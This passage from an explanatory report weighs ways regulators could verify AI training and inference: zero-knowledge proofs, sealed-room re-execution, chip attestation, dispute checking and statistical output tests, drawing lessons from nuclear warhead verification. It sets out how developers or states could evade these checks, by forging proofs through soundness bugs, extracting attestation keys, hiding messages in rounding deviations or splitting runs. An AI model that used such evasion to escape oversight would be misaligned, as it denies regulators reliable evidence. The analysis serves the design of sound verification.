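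Proving only a random sample of requests already makes the computation required less of an obstacle. Using zkLLM's speed on a 13-billion-parameter model, Cankaya calculates that 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day for a fleet of 200,000 chips. If all the proofs passed, the regulator could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips, assuming proving time continues to grow with the square root of model size.

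### Getting exactly the same numbers

Rerunning a computation gives a clear pass or fail only if honest runs produce the same numbers every time. If the checker has to accept small differences, a developer could hide messages in them or run undeclared work alongside the declared work.

Rounding differences had seemed to rule out exact matches without slowing the chips. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested ordinary inference software on Nvidia chips and found that the results were usually repeatable to the last bit. The order of addition depended on the software and the shape of the data, not on chance. To repeat a result, a checker needs to know five things:

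- the chip model
- the exact weights
- how the developer split the work across chips
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch that the chips processed together

Only the batch size changes while the service is running, so the developer has to log one extra integer per forward pass. The exceptions were a few routines for compressed models, which added numbers in an order that varied from run to run.

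The checker does not need the same chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips. In a test of a 4-billion-parameter model's attention calculations on a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values matched.

For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that three server processors could rerun 3,200 exchanges of average length in a day. Imitating the order in which the chip adds numbers would raise the number of processors needed to at least 30. If 0.1% of all exchanges were false, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

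However, those 3,200 exchanges come from only 50 batches. A developer that falsified whole batches would have a 95% chance of escaping detection, because 50 random batches would probably include no falsified ones. The auditor could instead sample one exchange from each of 3,200 batches. This should require about as much computation, because in Cankaya's tests the content of the other requests in a batch did not affect an answer.

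The upper estimate is less reassuring. With ten times as many exchanges and texts of 100,000 tokens, the same method gives about 460 processors, or 4,600 with the allowance for imitating the chip. (Cankaya's figure is 275, apparently because it leaves out the 60% utilisation assumed in the smaller estimate.)

The tests did not cover training, where the developer would still have to make additions run in a fixed order. To monitor a large training run, the recording devices would also have to surround the whole cluster or handle the much heavier traffic between its servers.

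### What could go wrong in the sealed room

The regulator has to trust its own computer and the guards, cameras and seals that prevent tampering. The developer faces a greater risk, because a machine built by the regulator is in the same room as its model. Even a few leaked bits could matter. The regulator's computer could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result, because the regulator would notice that no verdict came out. The two sides would have to agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate.

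The full system exists only as a design, so it has no record of failures, but related efforts give reasons for caution. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The design therefore has each side trust its own computer.

Earlier schemes for rerunning parts of a training run were much weaker. In one, Proof-of-Learning, the developer saves the weights at intervals and the checker reruns the stretches in which the weights changed most. This assumes that honest training usually makes small changes. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have demonstrated many practical attacks on such schemes.

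### Statements signed by chips

Hardware attestation does not require rerunning the computation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a report of the software it is running. The developer passes the report to the regulator, which checks the signature and whether the software matches the version it approved. The software runs in a protected area of the chip, called a trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner.

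Hardware attestation is fast because the chip does its normal work only once. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple favor it partly because they consider cryptographic methods "egregiously expensive" for AI. They add that hardware could also block forbidden uses, whereas a proof can only verify work already done.

But existing products are not ready for large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reported in April that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 did not yet support work spread over several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that a later generation would. A frontier run uses hundreds or thousands of chips. The H100 also relies on a protected area in the server's main processor to verify its reports, so the regulator has to trust that processor's maker too.

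In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. All three used a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Institute of Technology used TEE.fail to extract secret keys. According to The Hacker News (2025), these included keys for signing attestation reports, taken from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted.

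With these keys, an attacker could run AI work without protection and still pass Nvidia's checks. A regulator would then receive a valid signature on a false statement, which would have the same effect as a soundness bug.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, which gives an attacker a pattern to exploit. Only new hardware can fix this, and according to the paper, waiting for a robust fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

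Intel and AMD both published advisories about TEE.fail. Chipmakers generally don't promise that these products will stop attacks that need a device inside the server. That makes some sense in cloud computing, where the cloud company guards its own buildings and customers mainly need protection from one another and from the company's software. Under an AI rule, however, the developer being checked may own the servers. Ansari concludes that a substantial gap remains between commercial attestation and attestation that could resist a government with physical access. A regulator could narrow the gap by guarding the servers, but it would then depend on physical security, much as it would with the sealed facility.

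### Chipmakers and treaties

A treaty would also need every member to trust the few companies that own the hardware designs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this a liability, because no single firm's supply chain should decide whether a rival government has complied. Cankaya doubts that commercial vendors could convince governments that they can resist foreign intelligence services, let alone those of their own country. Inspecting the chips would not remove the need for this trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the layout unchanged and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

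New chips designed for verification might be more trustworthy, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect them to take six to ten years to design, formally verify, manufacture, certify and install across clusters. They estimate 36 months for their own system of proofs. An open chip design that all sides could inspect would reduce dependence on vendors, but they think international coordination would add further delay.

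The 36 months cover only the work up to a proof of concept, whereas the six to ten years run until regulators can use the chips, so regulators would have to wait longer than 36 months for the proof system too.

Other estimates for hardware are shorter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives one to three years for adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers, and two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time to replace most of the old ones. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years until enough of the chips are in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

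The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, with a serious effort, governments could probably verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years, using special-purpose hardware installed alongside existing equipment. The forecast of six to ten years is therefore reasonable for new AI chips, but it does not apply to simpler devices added to servers that developers already own.

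### Letting several parties check one another

In dispute-based checking, a client gives the same job to two or more parties and compares their answers. If the answers differ, a referee finds the first step where the computations disagree and recomputes only that step. Verde (Arun et al.) applies this method to neural networks.

Suppose two companies each train the same model for 100,000 steps and end up with different weights. Each has saved the weights every 1,000 steps and sends a referee the hashes of those 100 checkpoints. The hashes match up to step 41,000 and differ at step 42,000. Both companies rerun those 1,000 steps and send a hash for every tenth step, then rerun the ten steps leading to the first mismatch, hashing each one. This identifies the first disputed step after each company has repeated about 1% of the run.

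The companies then send the referee hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where the inputs agree but the outputs do not, and runs that operation itself. The company with the wrong output loses. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, storing 100 checkpoints would take a few terabytes.

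The referee is guaranteed to accept the right answer if at least one party is honest, however many others cheat. If every party cheats and they give different answers, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that party's false result. If they agree on a false answer in advance, no dispute begins.

Two companies that want to hide the same violation could collude to defeat the system. Rival governments are much less likely to collude, but they are the least willing to share their models. In Verde, the referee has the model's structure, starting weights and training data, and the second party needs them too.

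The method is also expensive for large training runs. Each party must do the whole job, using software that adds numbers in the same order on every chip. This software made training and inference take about 60% longer on a model with 1 billion parameters. Running the job with two parties would therefore cost about 3.2 times as much as one ordinary run, or $320 million for a $100 million run if the slowdown were the same at that scale.

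Some blockchain systems cut this cost by accepting a result unless somebody challenges it. On Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, challengers have seven days, according to Virani (2026), in *AZR*. At least one honest challenger must stay online and have a financial reason to act throughout that time. The safeguard also fails if people act on the result before the period ends. This would be a serious problem for AI releases, because a regulator that discovered a false claim after seven days could not recall weights people had already downloaded.

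### Testing whether answers fit the declared model

A statistical check is useful when the checker has the weights but cannot reproduce every number exactly. *DiFR* proposes one that works on the text of an answer. The company gives the checker its answers, settings and the seed that determined its random choices.

Most inference software gives each possible next token a score, adds random noise generated from the seed, and picks the token with the highest total. The checker repeats this calculation on a trusted copy of the model. If the company's answer contains "stream" but the checker's totals are 8.31 for "river" and 8.29 for "stream", the gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding. A gap of 3 would be suspicious. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range for honest systems.

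Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest systems. In tests on three models with up to 30 billion parameters, the method needed only 300 tokens to separate honest answers almost perfectly from those of a model version compressed to 4 bits per weight. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory to 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The company does no extra work apart from sharing the seed. The checker runs a single pass over the finished text, which is often three to five times faster per token than generating it. Anyone can apply the method to an open-weight model without the seed if they request answers with no randomness. For a secret model, the checker would need access to the weights, so the method would again require something like the sealed facility.

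The accuracy of a statistical check depends on how much honest systems differ. For the largest model, *DiFR* pooled results from different Nvidia chips to define the honest range. With that range, the standard score missed a slightly higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, and a bug that picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. Using the same hardware and software as the company solved both problems, as did a score that gave more weight to rare large gaps. Another inference program, Hugging Face, differed so much from the reference that an honest company using it could have looked as if it had compressed the model's working memory.

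The tests allowed false alarms for 1% of honest batches of text, so a regulator that checked 10,000 honest batches would wrongly flag about 100. It would need larger batches or a second test before accusing anyone. A mismatch can also come from an honest mistake. *DiFR* cites a comparison of companies that served Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, in which some matched the reference system's use of tools only 61% to 72% of the time. It also cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped Claude from choosing the most likely tokens.

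Simpler statistical checks are easier to fool. One measures how improbable the answer is under the declared model. In the tests, a company could hide that it had compressed its model by adjusting the sampling temperature until the average improbability matched the declared model's.

Other checks compare short fingerprints of the model's intermediate values. *DiFR*'s version detected 4-bit compression from two tokens, but fingerprints cannot show how the company chose the words, because it could run the declared model over any text it liked and hand over a matching fingerprint.

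Cankaya objects that even good statistical checks leave some room for hidden messages, because they only limit how much an answer can deviate. The checks are less suited to a treaty whose members might use small deviations to smuggle out information than to a customer who suspects a company of serving a cheaper model.

The table compares these methods with zero-knowledge proofs. Several of the overheads are estimates, and they cover different kinds of work.

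| Method | Root of trust | Confidentiality | Overhead | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs | cryptographic assumptions, circuit and verifier code | hides weights, but usually not architecture | often thousands of times the original work; an estimated 2–10% slowdown of training, plus proof costs, if only samples are proved | missing checks in circuits and verifiers, with at least three exploits |
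| Re-execution in a sealed facility | each side's own computer, and physical security | secrets stay in the developer's building | an estimated 30 or more processors a day for a sample of inference | attacks on earlier training checks; full design not yet built |
| Hardware attestation | chipmakers, and guards against physical access | hides weights and data if the protected area holds | low | keys extracted in 2025 allowed false reports |
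| Dispute-based checking | at least one honest party | other parties and the referee see the model | about 3.2 times the original cost with two parties | accepts a false result if every party cheats |
| Statistical checks | a trusted copy of the model, and the measured range of honest results | checker needs the weights | none for the company; one pass over each sampled text for the checker | misses some small deviations; simpler versions can be fooled |

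## How far a licence or a treaty could rely on a proof

Each of these methods requires the regulator to trust something. For a cryptographic proof, the main risk is that someone knows of a flaw in the circuit or the verifier, and this risk can be far larger than the proof system's theoretical error rate.

### The arithmetic of residual trust

A proof system that works as designed gives strong guarantees. In the system of Liang and colleagues, a developer has only a negligible chance of going undetected if it uses weights it did not commit to, changes the architecture or training objective, or reports a false test score. If 1% of the entries in a matrix product were wrong, the random checks that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would miss the error with probability 10^−20.

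Suppose there is a 5% chance, a figure invented for illustration, that the developer knows a soundness bug that nobody has reported. A developer that knows such a bug can make the verifier accept a false claim every time, while one that doesn't has a 10^−20 chance of getting one accepted. The overall probability that a false claim passes is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10^−20, or almost exactly 5%. Doubling the number of samples would cut the sampling error to 10^−40 but leave the total at almost exactly 5%.

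The share of accepted proofs that were false could be well below 5%, because not every developer would cheat. If 100 of 1,000 developers would cheat given the chance, about five of them would know a flaw. If the other 95 complied because they had no way to cheat, five of the 1,000 accepted claims would be false, or 0.5%. But those five would probably concern the training runs that the regulator most wanted to catch.

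Nobody can yet replace the invented 5% with a measured figure, because published collections and audits leave out the flaws that matter here, which are the ones nobody has reported. The figure would also change with every release, because a new version can fix one flaw and add others.

A known flaw also changes how well penalties deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a rule from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied adversaries that want to cheat without getting caught. Punishment deters such adversaries if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. A $300 million fine with a 10% chance of detection would therefore deter those who would gain less than $30 million by cheating.

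A developer that knows of a soundness bug can run the public verifier on its own computer and confirm that a forged proof passes before submitting it, so it faces almost no risk of being caught at submission. The fine deters it only if someone might later find the bug and recheck the old claim. If the developer puts the chance of that at 60%, the same fine outweighs any gain below $180 million.

### A licensing authority and a treaty partner

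A licensing authority can treat an accepted proof as one piece of evidence among several. It can inspect the data centre, subpoena records, fine a company that lied, and order every developer to install repaired software by a set date. It can also get evidence from people whose interests differ from the developer's. A cloud company that rents out chips keeps its own billing records, and an engineer who knows about a forged proof can report it.

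Some of this supporting evidence already exists in cloud companies' records of chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use. Ansari, who sorts 20 hardware-level governance mechanisms by readiness, rates these records as usable today. Software has used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against companies that try to disguise their work. The records also don't cover data centres that developers own.

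These powers help with a form of cheating that a proof about a single run cannot reveal. Training the open model BLOOM took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. Ansari cites a calculation by the research organisation RAND that a developer could hide such a run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations. Each job could start from the previous job's final weights and come with a valid proof that it stayed below a limit of, say, 10^23 operations. An authority that can compare the records of several cloud companies might see that the jobs belong together.

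If a proof fails, a treaty partner has far fewer safeguards than a licensing regulator. Cankaya plans for a worst case in which a government and all its companies work together to break the rules, with help from some of the world's best hackers. A foreign inspector has no subpoena power, and in this worst case the courts and police belong to the government that is cheating. A state also has many cryptographers and a strong incentive to keep secret any flaw they find.

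Cankaya notes that such a state could rehearse its attacks in private on copies of the verification equipment. Attacking a guarded facility would still be hard, because each attack has to get past every layer of defence at once and the copy may differ from the real equipment. But an attacker can copy a proof system's verifier exactly, because it is public software.

A soundness bug also takes almost no effort to reuse, because somebody who knows of a missing check can forge any number of proofs with it. Ansari points out that a state with a specialised laboratory can tamper with individual chips but cannot realistically do so with thousands. In this respect a soundness bug is more like a back door that a factory builds into every chip, which Ansari considers the more serious threat from states.

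Rivals would also distrust each other's code. A missing constraint looks the same whether a programmer forgot it or left it out on purpose, so a state that helped write the circuit could plant a flaw and later call it a mistake.

Failed checks are also harder to handle under a treaty than under a licence. If a proof fails, the cause may be cheating, a software bug or a flipped bit. A licensing authority can send engineers to find out. Cankaya warns that a treaty would quickly collapse if members treated every technical fault as a violation, and that cheats would exploit it if members excused every fault. Members would need to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a clear finding.

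### What the proposals would let a proof decide

Researchers who have proposed ways to verify compliance with AI rules give proofs very different roles. Most do not say directly what a proof could settle on its own, so the middle column of the table is an inference from their designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is by Baker and colleagues, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart.

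| Proposal | What a proof could decide alone | What else the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | whether a declared run kept to its limits on compute, procedure and data, once the system exists | a recording device on the network cables, and a way to find undeclared data centres |
| Cankaya | whether a sampled piece of work matches its record, if proofs become practical | recording devices, guards and defences against hidden communication |
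| Baker and colleagues | nothing, although a proof could help analyse evidence confidentially | several independent layers of verification |
| Scher and Thiergart | little until the technology matures | physical access to data centres and a count of the chips |
| Ansari | nothing yet, because proofs of training still need basic research | inspections, chip registries and power monitoring |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the technology has to exist before negotiations begin, because states trust an agreement when they can check it. They cite the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which inspectors account for nuclear material, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors visit declared sites. They contrast these with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without a verification system.

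These cases are good evidence that verification matters, but the successful ones used declarations and inspections, and none needed cryptography. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras straight away. Proofs are therefore most useful to have ready where states or companies would refuse that access, for example to protect their model weights.

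The proposals also differ on which rules are worth checking. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with a compute threshold, the claim their system could check with the fewest resources. Cankaya expects that total training compute would reveal too little for a treaty between rivals, who may want rules about which models anyone can deploy and for what purposes. Even a perfect proof of compute would not show whether anyone was following those rules.

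Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give proofs more weight than anyone else does. They write that, apart from the recording device, which they treat separately, the auditor would have to trust only one public program, the specifications of the special circuits, and the soundness of the zkVM. Their reference zkVM is RISC Zero's, the one with the missing register check in 2025. RISC Zero has fixed that flaw, and the design could use another zkVM, but the example shows that any item on this short list can contain an unnoticed critical mistake.

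Baker and colleagues reduce this risk with six layers of verification that are largely independent of one another:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

"Verifying International Agreements on AI" argues that each of its six layers of verification, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. But it says states will probably be able to get around the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The other three need little preparation, though how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

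Layers that fail for different reasons reduce residual trust in a way that extra samples cannot. Suppose whistleblowers and intelligence agencies each have a 30% chance of exposing a violation, again an invented figure. A false claim would then have about a 2.5% chance (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7) of passing the verifier and escaping both, compared with 5% for the verifier alone. This assumes the layers fail independently, but a state that frightened its engineers into silence might also make them harder for foreign agencies to recruit.

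### The nuclear warhead precedent

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. If a treaty limits the number of warheads, inspectors must be able to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains that the host needs assurance that the inspection equipment reveals no secrets, while the inspector needs assurance that it works as designed and that nobody has tampered with it. The inspector's requirement is difficult to meet because the equipment usually stays with the host between visits.

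The traditional answer is an *information barrier*, a device that measures the warhead in detail but shows only a green or red light. Both sides have to trust its complicated electronics. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), by the same three researchers, proposes a way to avoid the secret measurement.

The host shines neutrons through the object onto an array of detectors. Suppose a real warhead lets 430 neutrons through to one detector, a number the host wants to keep secret. Both sides agree that every detector should show 1,000 at the end. The host secretly preloads that detector with a count of 570, so a real warhead brings the total to 1,000, give or take about 32 from random variation. A fake that lets through 610 would bring it to 1,180. An inspector who sees about 1,000 on every detector learns neither 430 nor 570.

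The host could try to cheat by loading a detector with 390 to match the fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at the last minute which prepared detector array goes with the object being tested and which goes with a reference warhead. If the host prepared one array for the fake and another for the reference, there is a 50% chance that the inspector pairs them as the host intended. After ten independent rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 1,024.

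In *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the idea. They praised the inspector's last-minute choice but found that the test shows only that the objects match one another, so a set of empty containers would pass. The inspector therefore needs a reference warhead known to be genuine, and has to keep track of it between inspections. AI regulators face the same problem with commitments, since a proof can show that a million answers came from one committed model without showing that evaluators examined that model.

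*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a possible solution, a "Warhead Passport", which is a chain of cryptographic commitments covering each warhead's whole life. Inspectors could later challenge past entries and receive zero-knowledge proofs about them. Cankaya suggests a similar rule for AI, requiring developers to commit to every saved version of a model during and after training.

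Some other difficulties that Marleau and colleagues list would matter less for AI proofs. A neutron measurement can take hours, so inspectors could do little more than a few dozen per warhead, whereas an auditor could check thousands of random entries in a training run. A misaligned detector reveals part of the secret count, while a failed zero-knowledge proof should reveal nothing about the weights. But they also warn that a state may have reasons to fail a test on purpose, as a threat or to keep its rivals uncertain, and this applies to AI proofs too.

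Zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads has developed slowly. Glaser and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the technology had to be developed right away to be ready for the next negotiations. In April 2015, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, an article in an American Physical Society newsletter, reported little progress, or need for progress, since the 2014 paper. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) still described the demonstration of a trusted inspection system as a future breakthrough.

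Researchers were still testing ways around the trust problem in 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes an experiment in which a measuring device distinguished highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium. The researchers used analog electronics because nobody can fully inspect a modern digital chip's tiny structures. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* describes a design in which the host supplies the part of the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector supplies the software that runs on it. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* traces joint work on such questions back to the late 1990s and calls them a continuing challenge.

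The United States and Russia accepted limited checks in practice under New START, a nuclear treaty. Inspectors could make only simple neutron counts, mainly to confirm that certain delivery systems carried no nuclear material. They checked beforehand that the detector responded to a test source, but did little to test its software for tampering. Testing a proof system with an honest prover has the same weakness, because it doesn't show whether the system would catch a dishonest one.

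Cryptographic proofs avoid part of this problem. A state can write its own verifier from the published specification and run it at home on computers it trusts, so the host never has custody of the verifier. The problem remains for the device that records network traffic, which sits inside the host's data centre for months.

Cankaya proposes getting round this by keeping the jointly trusted parts extremely simple. A fibre splitter, two strands of glass fused together, copies the light signal to electronics supplied by each side. Both sides can check the splitter under a microscope, and neither has to trust the other's chips.

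### Safeguards and their record

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the program that checks their proofs to be public so that anyone can audit it. Openness has helped outsiders find flaws in Jolt, Solana's proof program and several other systems. But a flaw remained in Zcash's Orchard circuit for four years despite scrutiny by expert cryptographers. Public code also lets a dishonest prover practise attacks on an exact copy of the verifier. A treaty would still need public code, because no state would accept a secret verifier written by its rival.

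A regulator could require two proofs of the same claim from unrelated proof systems. Cankaya's sealed facility similarly contains computers from three suppliers, so an attacker would need a flaw in each. If each proof system had a 5% chance of a known flaw and the flaws were independent, there would be a 0.25% chance that a false claim could pass both. For the sampled training checks that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, adding an equally expensive second system would raise the total from about $326,000 to $652,000, or 0.65% of the cost of a $100 million run.

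Flaws in different proof systems may not be independent. OtterSec found the same kind of hashing mistake in six systems, and several zkVMs got integer division wrong. Two systems could also rely on the same incorrect description of how a chip rounds numbers. If 1 percentage point of the 5% came from errors common to both systems, a false claim would pass about 1.2% of the time, almost five times as often as with independent flaws.

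A cheaper option is to check one proof with two separately written verifiers. This would probably have caught Jolt's skipped comparison, which would have gone unnoticed only if the second team had made the same omission. It would not have caught the Orchard flaw, because both verifiers would have checked proofs for the same faulty circuit.

In Cankaya's design, the inspector keeps hashes of all the recorded traffic and can demand the underlying data years later, so anyone who cheats has to fool future software as well as today's. The equivalent for a proof system would be to ask developers to prove their old claims again after a flaw in the circuit is fixed.

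The obstacle is storage. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes, so saving them at each of 100,000 training steps would take 81 petabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest saving occasional checkpoints and recomputing the steps in between, which also requires the developer to keep the state of the optimiser, the order of the data and the exact software settings. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the weights take up only 81 terabytes, but checking a random step means repeating about 500 steps on average, at a cost of about $500,000 on a $100 million run. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the weights take up 810 terabytes and a check costs about $50,000.

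A developer could still claim that it had lost the records. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume that a party has broken the rules if it refuses to cooperate. A licence could include the same presumption, provided that developers knew from the start which records to keep.

**A switch to stop accepting proofs** is the safeguard with the best record. Zcash and Solana each shut off a faulty system within days of learning about the flaw. A licensing authority could use one with little disruption if it had another way to check claims in the meantime, such as an inspection.

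Treaty members would have to decide who can suspend acceptance of proofs when someone reports a flaw in the verifier. A state could falsely claim to have found a flaw in order to stall a rival whose training depended on approved proofs. Ansari describes proposals to require approval from most or all of a group of governments before anyone can disable chips remotely. That rule would be a poor fit here, because a state exploiting a flaw could vote to keep the broken verifier in use. If any member could suspend acceptance, with inspections taking over automatically, the exploiting state could not block the suspension, and states would gain less from false claims.

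**A duty to report flaws.** The makers of Ceno took about four months to install a fix of one or two lines, and the company behind Zcash kept its first flaw secret for eleven months. A licence could require developers and makers of proof systems to report a flaw to the regulator within days, and the regulator could then suspend the verifier before publishing anything. The duty would be much weaker in a treaty, because nobody could show when a rival's intelligence agency had first learned of a flaw. Public rewards and independent searches for flaws would still help by shortening the time a secret flaw stays useful.

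### What the law accepts today

No AI law or regulator appears to accept a cryptographic proof as conclusive evidence that a developer has complied. Ansari found in April 2026 that the rules in the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on self-reported compute, and that none had an independent technical way to check the figures. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers and has no legal power to require this.

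Under the EU's AI Act, a provider could send the Commission a proof along with its compute estimate, because the guidelines allow any method that is accurate to within 30%. But the Act gives such a proof no special status, and the Commission could still demand the records behind it. Providers whose estimates fall just below the threshold have little reason to volunteer a proof, because an exact figure could put them above it.

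Hashim and colleagues reported in December 2026 on three proposals in the US Congress to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, and another would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the proposals depends on cryptographic proofs, but evaluators inside a company could use proofs to confirm that the model the company later serves to the public is the one they tested.

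Ansari advises governments not to pass laws that depend on mechanisms still in research, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. Ansari recommends funding the research and meanwhile relying on measures that already work, such as cloud companies' records. Baker and colleagues suggest pilot projects between developers and government AI institutes, and contests in which outsiders try to break the proposed systems. Such a pilot could also begin to supply the data that the invented 5% lacks, by counting the flaws that skilled attackers find in a system its makers believe is ready.
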